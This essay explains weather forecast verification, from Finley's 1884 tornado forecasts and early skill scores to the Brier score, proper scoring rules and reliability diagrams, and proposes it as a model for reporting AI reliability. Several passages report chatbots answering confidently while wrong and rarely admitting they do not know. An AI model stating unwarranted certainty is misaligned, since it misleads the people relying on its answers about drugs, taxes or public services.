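# Weather forecast verification as a model for reporting the reliability of AI systems

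## What it means to verify a forecast

Forecast verification is the practice of comparing forecasts with what actually happened, under rules fixed beforehand by the checker, to measure how good the forecasts were. Meteorologists have done it since the nineteenth century, and some national weather services now routinely publish the results. According to the *Forecast accuracy* page of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, 91.0% of its forecasts of the next day's maximum temperature in 2025–26 were within 2 °C of the actual temperature, as were 83.3% of its forecasts of the overnight minimum. The page also reports that only 65% of flood forecasts met the Bureau's targets for lead time, which is how far ahead of the event a forecast gives warning. The UK Met Office publishes similar figures by season. In the winter of 2025–26, 96% of its maximum temperature forecasts were right to within 2 °C one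 day ahead, and 74% five days ahead.

Someone who asks an AI assistant about a drug dose or a tax rule can rarely look up a comparable figure. AI developers do publish test results, mostly in system cards, which usually accompany a model's release. But tests designed to expose weaknesses don't show how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI, for example, explains in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it built a set of safety tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", meaning what people ordinarily type into the product.

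One exception is OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that accompanied the GPT-5 models in August 2025 and gives rates of factual error in real ChatGPT use. For the model gpt-5-main, 9.6% of claims were incorrect and 11.6% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The chart is much closer to what a weather service publishes, though it covers a single moment. The Bureau's temperature graph goes back to 2015–16, which is long enough for the Bureau to conclude that its two-day temperature forecast is now about as accurate as its one-day forecast was ten years ago.

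Users can't easily check AI answers themselves. Anyone who plans a picnic around a dry forecast learns by evening whether it was right, but someone given a wrong answer about a tax rule may never find out. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) pointed out that false answers are hardest to catch when they are worded confidently. The more people trust AI, the less likely they are to catch these errors.

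### The parts of a verification

Verification requires a forecast archived before anyone knew the outcome, a definition of the event, and an observation that all sides accept as the truth. It also requires a score, a baseline to compare it with, and a count that includes every case. If any of these is missing, a determined forecaster can get almost any result they want.

Forecasters archive their predictions because people tend to remember forecasts as better than they were, and because it is easy to fit a model to past weather. *Verification Handbook* (Tveter, 2022), written for the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, describes verification as checking whether predictions agree with *new* observations. If a model's builders tuned it on last year's weather, its success in reproducing that weather is very little evidence that it can predict future weather.

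The event needs a definition because "rain tomorrow" doesn't specify whether drizzle counts. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which maintains a public guide to the subject, provides Finnish forecasts for the city of Tampere in 2003 as practice data. The lowest category in those forecasts included every day with up to 0.2 mm of precipitation, so a day with a few drops was counted with the dry days. The Bureau of Meteorology's margin of 2 °C is a similar choice. The same forecasts would score lower than the Bureau's 91.0% with a margin of 1 °C and higher with 3 °C. This does no harm as long as the Bureau states the margin and doesn't change it after seeing the results.

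To check a rain forecast, meteorologists usually treat the reading from a rain gauge as the truth. Gauges also make errors, but meteorologists ignore them most of the time, which the Working Group considers acceptable when errors in the observations are much smaller than errors in the forecasts. Coverage is a bigger limitation. The Bureau issues forecasts for more than 15,000 locations but checks its temperature forecasts only at the roughly 500 with reliable observations, so the national figure is a poor guide to forecast accuracy at a remote cattle station.

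To verify an AI assistant's answers, somebody first has to decide what to check them against. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, used official government sources when it tested chatbots on questions about public services. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the chatbots gave many correct answers, but that quality varied widely, particularly on specialised or less common queries, and that they rarely admitted to not knowing. User ratings, such as a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply, are no substitute for such a source. Tveter argues that a measure of public satisfaction with a forecasting service is not a verification score, because satisfaction depends on many things besides the agreement between forecasts and observations, and the same reasoning applies to ratings of chatbots.

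The cases counted have to include routine forecasts and those that were badly wrong. Even then, the total can mislead. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns that pooling many forecasts biases the result towards the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather. Breaking the results down by season or region helps if each group still has enough cases to support a conclusion.

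### Scoring a year of rain forecasts

The score and the baseline are easiest to explain with numbers. The Working Group's guide includes a made-up year of daily forecasts for one place, each of them simply "rain" or "dry":

| | It rained | It stayed dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "rain" | 82 | 38 | 120 |
| Forecast "dry" | 23 | 222 | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

*Accuracy* is the level of agreement between forecasts and outcomes. For yes/no forecasts, the simplest measure is the fraction correct, which here is (82 + 222) / 365, or 83%.

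Whether 83% is good depends on how often it rains. The *base rate* is how often the event happens over all cases. In this year it rained on 105 of 365 days, or 29%, so a person who forecast "dry" every day would have been right 71% of the time. A simple method like this is called a *baseline*, and a forecast with the same error as the baseline has zero skill. A US weather service note, *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972), names the usual standards of comparison, including climatology (the long-term average for the place and season) and persistence (the assumption that tomorrow will be like today).

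*Skill* is the share of the baseline's error that the forecast removes:

skill = (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The always-dry method was wrong on 105 days. The forecaster was wrong on 61, with 38 false alarms and 23 missed wet days. The forecaster's skill is (105 − 61) / 105, or 0.42. A perfect forecaster would get 1, one no better than the baseline would get 0, and a worse one would get a negative number. "Right 83% of the time" sounds more impressive than "removes 42% of the error", but both describe the same year of forecasts.

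A skill figure is close to meaningless without its baseline. The Working Group also calculates skill for this table against random guessing, where the guesser forecasts "rain" on just as many days but picks the days blindly. Such a guesser would be wrong on about 156 days on average, so the skill rises to 0.61. The forecasts are the same, and the score is higher only because the baseline is weaker. The Working Group adds that random chance is usually not the best standard in meteorology. For rare events, accuracy is also close to meaningless, as critics of John Finley's American tornado forecasts pointed out in 1884.

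### Calibration, resolution and sharpness

Many forecasts give a probability instead of a yes or no, so a single outcome reveals very little about a forecast's quality. A dry day does not make a forecast of a 70% chance of rain wrong. An outsider can check *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the days with a 70% forecast, about 70% should turn out wet.

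The Bureau of Meteorology's *Understanding forecast accuracy and verification* (2026) reports how often actual rainfall exceeded the amounts the Bureau forecast. For each place and day, the Bureau forecasts the amounts of rain that it thinks have a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being exceeded. In 2025–26, actual rainfall exceeded them 19%, 49% and 80% of the time. These results are close to the forecast chances, but the gaps at 25% and 75% suggest that the forecast ranges were somewhat too wide, with the high amounts a little too high and the low amounts a little too low.

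The Bureau stresses that a few forecasts are not enough to show whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten independent days, there is still about a 15% chance that it will rain on five or fewer of them.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, however. It rained on 29% of the days in the made-up year, so a forecaster who announced a 29% chance of rain every morning would have been perfectly calibrated. Those forecasts would still have been useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella, because they would not have distinguished rainy days from dry ones.

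What this forecaster lacks is *resolution*, which is how far outcomes differ between the cases a forecaster rates likely and those rated unlikely. The forecaster in the table has plenty of it. Rain fell on 82 of the 120 days with a "rain" forecast, or 68%, but on only 23 of the 245 days with a "dry" forecast, or 9%. Now let that forecaster say "68%" in place of "rain" and "9%" in place of "dry". For that year the new forecasts are exactly as well calibrated as the constant 29%, and a person could plan a week around them. (The next year's frequencies would differ somewhat, so the forecaster would have to keep checking.)

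Forecasts can have high resolution without being accurate. A forecaster who swapped the two labels, saying "dry" whenever the table has "rain" and vice versa, would have very poor accuracy but the same resolution as before. Anyone who noticed the swap could reverse the forecasts.

*Sharpness* is the tendency to state probabilities near 0% or 100%. It is a property of the forecasts alone, so one can measure it without knowing what weather occurred. Someone who tosses a coin each morning to choose between a 0% and a 100% chance of rain makes maximally sharp forecasts. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) explains that sharpness is relevant to resolution only if the forecasts are calibrated. Similarly, an AI assistant that gives every answer in the same certain tone is sharp, but its tone is not evidence that the answers are correct.

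*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows mathematically that assessing accuracy amounts to assessing calibration and resolution together. The Brier score, the standard measure of accuracy for probabilities, is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. It has a calibration part and a resolution part, and a reliability diagram plots the calibration part. Looking at the parts separately is still useful. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Attributes of Forecast Quality*, a guide for people who evaluate weather models, cautions that one or two measures are rarely enough. Developers who see only that a model is biased and poorly calibrated may fix those faults and, without noticing, damage accuracy and resolution that had been good.

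### Two meanings of "reliability"

Meteorologists also call calibration "reliability". When the Bureau of Meteorology calls its rainfall forecasts reliable, it means that events given a 50% chance happen about half the time. This usage is awkward because in ordinary English, and in most writing about AI, a reliable system is one that people can depend on. The OpenAI system card uses the word in this everyday sense when it cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

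A source can easily be reliable in one sense but not the other. The forecaster who says 29% every morning is perfectly reliable to a meteorologist, but nobody would rely on that forecaster for anything. Conversely, an assistant that answers 99% of questions correctly but states 80% confidence each time is poorly calibrated, though most people would be happy to depend on it.

From here on, "reliability" means how dependably a system does what its users rely on it to do, and "calibration" means the agreement between probabilities and frequencies. "Reliability" keeps its meteorological sense only in the names "reliability diagram" and "reliability term".

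### Three ways for a forecast to be good

All the measures so far compare forecasts with outcomes. Allan Murphy, a pioneer of verification research, thought that agreement with outcomes was only one of the things people mean when they call a forecast good. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three meanings: consistency, quality and value.

Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own best judgement. A forecaster who privately thinks rain has a 70% chance but announces "rain" without qualification has been inconsistent, whether or not it rains. Murphy called ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency" and held that it generally causes the largest possible loss of quality and value, in a passage Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*. Because forecasters' judgements are private, Brooks and Doswell (1996) could say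 nothing about consistency when they compared different ways of verifying a set of forecasts. Chatbots that attempt every question, like those in the Open Data Institute's test, seem to have the same fault, though it is much less clear what would count as a chatbot's own best judgement.

Quality is the match between forecasts and observations. Accuracy, skill, calibration and resolution all belong here.

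Value is the benefit people get from making decisions with the forecast, and a high-quality forecast can have little value. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right and helps almost nobody. An AI assistant that excels at questions its users could have answered themselves is similarly accurate but of little use. Conversely, a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but over the wrong towns would do very poorly on most standard scores, yet a forecaster writing a public warning could find it very useful. Where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with fog at an airport, it may make sense to forecast the event too often on purpose. Murphy noted that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that higher quality may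 even mean lower value unless the measurement accounts for the many aspects of quality.

Weather services' annual publications mostly cover quality, the only one of the three that an outsider can check with an archive of forecasts and a rain gauge. The verification formulas are public, and much of the software is free. People now consult AI systems as casually as they consult weather forecasts, which raises the questions of which verification practices could carry over to those systems and why their developers have not already adopted them.

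## Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 and the first skill scores

Arguments about how to count correct forecasts are almost as old as official forecasting. Robert FitzRoy, who ran Britain's Meteorological Department, began sending storm warnings to ports in February 1861. Another branch of his ministry checked them against the wind at coastal stations and counted each station separately. A warning for a stretch of coast with nine stations counted as nine warnings, so if only one station recorded a gale, FitzRoy had one success and eight failures. He protested, but a committee under the scientist Francis Galton dismissed the objection in 1866, a year after FitzRoy's death. By the committee's count, 61% of the warnings issued in December 1863 were correct, while a count by sea area, which is closer to modern practice, gives 90%.

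According to the Met Office's *Robert FitzRoy*, the department's public forecasts ended in May 1866, after the committee's report, but public demand soon brought the storm warnings back. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that an MP asked in August 1871 how many warnings the department had issued and how many had come true. The minister replied that the committee in charge could supply much of this information, but not in the form requested, and that it did not regard the warnings as prophecies.

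### The experiment

The first skill scores came out of an American dispute over the tornado forecasts of John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps. The Corps put him in charge of its tornado research in 1882 (Geelhart, *John P. Finley's Rules for Tornado Forecasting*). According to Murphy (1996) in *The Finley Affair*, Finley issued forecasts twice a day from March to May 1884 for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. He worked from surface weather maps and stated whether conditions in each district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Most of the forecasts covered eight hours, but the morning ones in May covered sixteen.

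To score them, Finley treated "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none. A tornado forecast counted as correct only if a funnel cloud's path lay clearly inside the district during the forecast period. These are the results for all three months:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
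| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The 28 tornadoes that Finley forecast are *hits*, the 72 tornadoes he forecast that did not occur are *false alarms*, and the 23 tornadoes he did not forecast are *misses*. The remaining 2,680 cases are correct forecasts of no tornado.

Finley's measure was the percentage of correct forecasts, which for the whole table is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Some districts did better still. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that a few had perfect scores for all three months. (A district with no tornadoes and no tornado forecasts would get a perfect score, of course.)

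### Forecasting "no tornado" every time

Finley published his results in July 1884. Two months later Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, replied in the same journal. Halbert (2021) reproduces the opening of the reply in *Finley's Tornado Predictions*. Gilbert thought the work showed encouraging progress, but he objected that Finley had treated forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as equally difficult. Anyone could match or beat the results "without any study of the meteorological record" by forecasting no tornado every time, which would have been right on 2,752 of the 2,803 occasions, or 98.2%.

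Gilbert added that this held for each of the periods Finley had published. It does hold for each month as a whole, but not for the eight-hour forecasts for May. Finley made 8 errors in those 558 forecasts, while never forecasting a tornado would have produced 14. He forecast ten tornadoes in that group and got eight right. Ten forecasts are too few to prove much, but the record is better than the pooled figures suggest.

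When the skill formula used for the rain forecasts is applied to the whole table, Finley's skill is (51 − 95) / 51, or −0.86, because the "no tornado" baseline makes 51 errors and he made 95. His forecasts were plainly useful, even though a score this far below zero implies that they were much worse than useless. A tornado occurred in 28% of the cases where Finley forecast one and in fewer than 1% of the cases where he didn't, a difference that would have mattered to someone with a storm cellar.

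Finley's 96.6% accuracy overstates his skill when read alone, but comparing it with the 98.2% from never forecasting a tornado makes his useful forecasts look worthless. Accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally bad, and when an event is rare, even a good forecaster who tries to catch it will raise more false alarms than hits. The same problem arises with rare harms from AI systems, where a system that never raised an alarm could also be right nearly all the time.

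### Gilbert's ratio and Peirce's measure

Gilbert's remedy was to leave out the 2,680 easy cases. He divided the hits by all the occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed:

28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228

He wasn't satisfied with this, because some of the hits would have come from luck. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, they would have coincided with a tornado about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.82 times. Gilbert subtracted these chance hits from the top and bottom of the fraction and called the result the *ratio of success*:

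(28 − 1.82) / (123 − 1.82) = 0.216

The correction is small because tornadoes are so rare that random guesses would correctly predict hardly any. It would matter much more for rain. Gilbert attributed what remained after the subtraction to "skill in inference". Meteorologists may have taken the word "skill" from this phrase, though Murphy leaves that open.

The logician and philosopher Charles Peirce used a different method in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, published in *Science* late in 1884. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some fraction *i* of the forecasts and that somebody guessing at random had made the rest. He took *i* as the measure of success.

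Suppose the guesser says "tornado" with some fixed probability *g*. When a tornado occurs, the pair forecast it with probability *i* + (1 − *i*)*g*, because the infallible forecaster always gets it and the guesser sometimes does. When no tornado occurs, only the guesser can raise a false alarm, so the probability of a "tornado" forecast is (1 − *i*)*g*. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves *i*. In other words, Peirce's measure is the share of tornadoes that the forecaster caught, minus the share of tornado-free cases in which the forecaster raised a false alarm:

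28 / 51 − 72 / 2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Finley's table is what one would expect if an infallible forecaster had made 52% of the forecasts and someone guessing at random had made the rest, predicting a tornado about one time in eighteen.

### Doolittle's two measures

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle produced a third answer within weeks. He reasoned that success depends both on the share of tornado forecasts that come true (28 of 100) and on the share of tornadoes that the forecaster catches (28 of 51), so he multiplied the two after correcting for chance. His formula turns out to be Peirce's measure multiplied by its mirror image, which compares how often a tornado followed each kind of forecast:

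(28/51 − 72/2,752) × (28/100 − 23/2,703) = 0.523 × 0.271 = 0.142

Doolittle himself pointed out that a forecaster who is wrong every time gets a perfect 1 on this measure. The measure is therefore closer to resolution than to accuracy.

In 1888 Doolittle tried applying Gilbert's correction for chance to Finley's own percentage. Someone who placed 100 tornado forecasts at random would make about 147.4 errors, and Finley made 95:

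(147.4 − 95) / 147.4 = 0.36

The same calculation gave 0.61 for the made-up year of rain forecasts. Meteorologists now call it the Heidke skill score, after a man who published it in 1926. Doolittle denied that it had any scientific value. He thought that correcting a worthless percentage for chance only made it harder to see that the percentage was worthless.

### What each measure rewards

Finley's forecasts score 0.966, 0.523, 0.36, 0.216 or 0.142 depending on the measure, and all five scores are calculated correctly. The easiest way to see what each measure rewards is to alter the forecasts and see how the scores change.

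Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, suggests one such change. Suppose Finley had tossed a coin whenever he was about to forecast a tornado, and had gone ahead only on heads. This would have removed about half of his hits and half of his false alarms at random. For a second change, suppose instead he had issued 100 more tornado forecasts, all of them wrong.

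| Measure | Finley's forecasts | With coin tosses | With 100 more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction correct | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.930 |
| Gilbert's ratio of success | 0.216 | 0.150 | 0.111 |
| Peirce's measure | 0.523 | 0.261 | 0.487 |
| Doolittle's first measure | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| Heidke score | 0.355 | 0.261 | 0.200 |

The coin tosses raise the fraction correct but lower all the other measures. A forecaster under pressure to improve the fraction correct could therefore do so by discarding information at random, which is a serious flaw in the measure.

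In the last column, a hundred extra false alarms cut Gilbert's ratio roughly in half but take only 0.036 off Peirce's measure, because Peirce divides false alarms by the 2,752 cases without a tornado. Each hit adds 1/51 to his measure and each false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so one hit makes up for about 54 false alarms. A forecaster who wants the best Peirce score should therefore forecast a tornado whenever the chance of one is above the base rate of 1.8%. To maximise the fraction correct, the forecaster should do so only when the chance is above 50%. Finley's tornado forecasts came true 28% of the time, well above the first threshold and well below the second.

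The better threshold depends on what people do with the warning, so no formula that uses only the four counts can identify it. Peirce seems to have recognized this, because his short paper also included an expression for the average profit per prediction, quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of forecasts. For Finley's table, if each hit saves *S* and each false alarm costs *C*, the average profit per forecast is (28*S* − 72*C*) / 2,803. This is positive when a hit saves more than about 2.6 times what a false alarm costs, whereas never forecasting a tornado earns nothing despite being right 98.2% of the time.

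Nichols, another contributor to the debate, made the general point in 1890 that the more a correct warning is worth compared with the harm from a false one, the lower the probability needed to justify a warning. Nichols also wanted forecasters to tell the public how certain they were, although numerical probability forecasts were still some years away.

Finley's success was almost certainly not just luck. Stephenson puts the standard error of Finley's Peirce score at 0.069, so the score of 0.523 is more than seven standard errors above zero. The standard error is probably a little too small, because it treats the cases as independent and tornadoes tend to come in outbreaks. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 51 tornadoes among the 2,803 forecasts, so adding more days without tornadoes would not have reduced it much.

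### The trouble with districts

All the formulas depend on the four counts, which were unreliable. Finley had more than 800 reporting stations, which he considered too few to cover the territory, and his reports were incomplete when he published. A correct forecast was recorded as a false alarm if nobody saw the tornado. Stephenson thinks the sparse network, more than any fault in the forecasting, explains why Finley forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as people reported.

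In *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), Hazen objected that a tornado five miles outside the forecast district counted against the forecaster twice, as a false alarm in one district and a miss in the next. He scored Finley's forecasts for June 1885 by Gilbert's simpler ratio and got 8 successes in 53 cases, or 15%. When he gave partial credit for near misses and included hurricanes and other destructive storms at a lower weight, the score rose to 49%.

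Some of Hazen's objections are good, but he chose his weights after studying the forecasts and the storms, and he described the choice as a working hypothesis. A scorer with that much freedom can change the result a lot without being dishonest. In 1887, Curtis scored the same month with the same formula and got 21% where Hazen had got 15%, so the two can't have counted the same cases in the same way. When Curtis merged neighbouring districts, the figure rose to 40%.

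Curtis concluded from this that forecasters should drop the fixed districts and instead place a rectangle of 400 by 600 miles on the map wherever the danger lay that day. The US weather service began issuing official tornado forecasts in the early 1950s and soon adopted rectangles of similar proportions.

### What the debate settled

By 1893 the main contributors agreed that the percentage of correct forecasts is a bad measure for rare events, and that forecasters deserve credit only for successes beyond those expected by chance. They agreed less on which measure to use instead. Clayton, who verified forecasts at an observatory near Boston, wanted to measure skill against the historical climate, arguing that everyone ought to know their local climate. Gilbert had used the frequencies in the forecast period itself, which is convenient but gives forecasters no credit for realising that a season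 will be unusual.

Doolittle doubted that any single number could properly sum up forecasts with three or more possible outcomes, such as fair, rain and snow. Peirce wrote that he had a solution but did not publish it. Every measure proposed since has needed arbitrary weights or restrictive assumptions, and according to Murphy, meteorologists now generally accept that no universally acceptable measure exists. The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen thought that even yes/no forecasts could not be reduced to one number. He preferred to publish the whole table, so that readers could see what weather had followed each kind of forecast. For the general public he recommended a statement "as direct and as free from excuses as possible".

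Apparently no one in the debate asked how a score might change the behaviour of the forecasters it measures, which is odd because Finley could easily have raised his percentage by never forecasting a tornado. Later meteorologists forgot much of what the debate had achieved. They reinvented Gilbert's simpler ratio at least twice, as the "threat score" and the "critical success index", and Peirce's measure reappeared in 1987 as the "true skill statistic".

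A geologist, a philosopher and a mathematician were able to correct Finley without his cooperation because he had published, for each month, how many forecasts of each kind he had made and how many had come true. Everything in the table can be calculated from those counts. If Finley had published only the 96.6%, Gilbert could have suspected a problem but could not have calculated the 98.2% or the 0.216.

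Summaries of the results could mislead readers. In May 1886, well after Gilbert's reply, the New Zealand Times' *Predicting Tornadoes* reported, citing a US Signal Service circular, that 3,201 of 3,228 "predictions of tornadoes" made in 1884 had been verified. Nearly all of them must have been predictions that there would be no tornado.

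## Rain probabilities in the United States and the reliability diagram

In 1890 Nichols asked forecasters to tell the public how certain they were. The US Weather Bureau, which became the National Weather Service in 1970, began doing this nationwide in 1965 by adding a numerical chance of rain to its public forecasts. Its meteorologists already had a score suited to such forecasts, and in 1966 they started collecting forecasts and outcomes from across the country.

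### From grades to percentages

In 1906 W. E. Cooke, who issued the weather forecasts for Western Australia, described a scheme for grading his confidence in each forecast from 5 (near certainty) down to 1 (the barest possibility). He counted how often the forecasts in each grade came true. Forecasters know how sure they are, and Cooke thought they should say so in the forecast. Meteorologists long regarded his work as the first on the subject, but Murphy (1998), in *The Early History of Probability Forecasts*, reported that parts of the reasoning are older.

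Others hoped to get the probabilities from weather records. Glahn, in *Operational NWP Postprocessing*, describes a study from 1905 in which Besson used 21 winters of observations to work out how often rain fell in Paris at given values of pressure and wind.

Numbers are also less ambiguous than words. In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, a report from the Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office, Stallard noted that some forecasters used "chance" for a probability of 50% and others for one below 20%. Stallard added that, to avoid criticism, forecasters too often predicted simply rain or no rain when they couldn't do so accurately. Winkler and Murphy (1975) wrote in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* that the private Travelers Weather Service and some government offices were already issuing rain probabilities before 1965.

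### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the Weather Bureau considered how a score changes a forecaster's behaviour, a question missing from the Finley debate. In a 1944 paper, which Lyons summarises, he had argued that probabilities would make forecasts more valuable and verification simpler. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) observed that it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to analyse the weather, so a forecaster may end up "playing the system". He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to do so.

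Written as a formula, his score is:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Brier's original version added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain". The two errors are always equal, so his scores for yes/no events are double those from the formula above and range from 0 to 2. The National Weather Service (1986) uses the halved form, as most people now do.

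Brier illustrated the score with ten real forecasts, for days of which three turned out wet:

| Forecasts for the ten days | Brier's form | Today's form |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's own probabilities | 0.19 | 0.095 |
| 30% every day | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 20% every day | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Someone who gives the same probability every day scores best by giving the base rate, here 30%, which scores 0.42. But nobody knows beforehand that three of the next ten days will be wet, so Brier also tried 20%, a figure that a forecaster might have taken from climate records, which scores 0.44. The small difference is the credit for realising that the period would be wetter than usual. Clayton wanted to give this credit, which Gilbert's method did not include. The forecaster's skill is 0.55 measured against a constant 30% and 0.57 against a constant 20%.

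Meteorologists still disagree about which baseline to use. *Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification* (Glahn, 2004) reviews a textbook in which one contributor recommends the frequencies in the sample itself. Glahn replies that the baseline for judging forecasters should be the historical record, because that is all they had when they made the forecasts.

### Why honest probabilities get the best score

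Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* but states *f*. With probability *p* it rains and the score is (1 − *f*)². Otherwise the score is *f*². The expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *f*² − 2*pf* + *p* = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster has no control over the last term, *p*(1 − *p*). The term before it is zero when *f* = *p* and positive for any other *f*, so the forecaster can expect the best score by stating exactly what he or she believes. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. (Strictly proper, in fact, because no other answer does equally well.)

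The square is essential. If the score were the plain difference between probability and outcome, its expected value would be

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*f* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*f*

This is a straight line in *f*, so the best choice is always at one end of the scale. Forecasters should say 100% whenever they think rain is more likely than not, and 0% whenever they think it less likely. Here is what a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain can expect:

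| Stated chance | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Meteorologists call it *hedging* when a forecaster states something other than his or her best estimate to improve a score. With a rare event such as a tornado, a forecaster scored on absolute error does best by saying 0% every time, which amounts to never predicting one. The forecaster hedges here by claiming to be sure, although in ordinary English a person who hedges sounds less certain. Stanski, Wilson and Burrows (1989), in *Survey of Common Verification Methods in Meteorology*, explain that meteorologists don't use absolute error for probabilities because it isn't strictly proper.

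Skill scores can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs even when the underlying score is proper. If a weather service calculated skill separately for each day, against a climatological forecast of 20%, and then averaged the results, the baseline's squared error would be 0.64 on a wet day and 0.04 on a dry one. Dividing by the baseline's error would make a given error count sixteen times as much on a dry day, so a forecaster who believed there was a 50% chance of rain would get the best expected score by forecasting about 6%. The distortion becomes negligible if the service adds up the errors over a whole season before dividing.

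A proper score also gives forecasters no reason to be honest if they care about something else. A commercial forecaster whose customers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine has a reason to overstate the chance of rain. Brier thought a little experience would be enough to keep forecasters honest if they did care about the score. A forecaster who tried to improve his score with unjustified probabilities of zero and one would soon learn that he was "fooling nobody but himself".

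### Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score of 0.2 doesn't reveal whether the forecaster is poorly calibrated, can't tell wet days from dry ones, or works somewhere with unpredictable weather. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into terms for each of these:

Brier score = reliability term − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, sort the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. Group *k* contains *n*ₖ forecasts with stated probability *f*ₖ, and it rained in a share *o*ₖ of them. The base rate over all *N* forecasts is *ō*. Then:

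- reliability term = (1/*N*) × Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²
- resolution = (1/*N*) × Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)²
- uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*)

The reliability term measures calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. Higher resolution is better, so the formula subtracts it. Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains. Its maximum is 0.25, where it rains on half of all days, and it is about 0.02 where it rains on one day in fifty. A desert forecaster can therefore get an excellent Brier score with no skill, so raw scores are a poor way to compare forecasters in Phoenix and Seattle.

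Here is a made-up set of 100 forecasts:

| Stated chance | Days | Wet days | Observed frequency | Reliability term | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 14 | 20% | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0.001 |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.015 | 0.026 |

Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the Brier score is 0.015 − 0.026 + 0.21 = 0.199. Averaging the 100 squared errors gives the same answer.

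Stating 30% every day would have scored 0.21, so the forecaster's skill is only (0.21 − 0.199) / 0.21, or 5%. But the forecaster is better than that at separating wet days from dry ones. If the forecaster had said 20%, 40% and 60% on the same days, the reliability term would have been zero and the skill 12%. Stating numbers that were too extreme lost the forecaster more than half of that skill.

The split follows from the algebra in the proof above. Within one group, the average squared error is (*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ). Averaging the first part over all the forecasts gives the reliability term. Averaging the second gives *ō*(1 − *ō*) minus the variance of the observed frequencies between groups, and this variance is the resolution. The split is exact only if all the forecast probabilities in a group are equal. If a group covers a range, such as 20% to 40%, a small remainder is left.

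### How to build and read a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram displays the same information as a picture. It takes five steps:

1. Sort the forecasts into *bins* by stated probability. If forecasters can use only a few values, each value can have its own bin. Otherwise, use ranges such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
2. For each bin, calculate the average stated probability and the share of cases in which the event happened.
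3. Plot one point per bin, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis.
4. Draw the diagonal from (0%, 0%) to (100%, 100%). Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on it, apart from chance variation.
5. Show the number of forecasts in each bin, either beside the points or in a small bar chart.

The forecaster in the last table has points at (10%, 20%), (40%, 40%) and (80%, 60%). The line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which indicates *overconfidence*. It rained more often than forecast when the stated probability was low, and less often when it was high. An *underconfident* forecaster has a line steeper than the diagonal. For example, if it rains on 10% of the days given a 30% chance and on 90% of those given a 70% chance, the forecasts should have been closer to 0% and 100%.

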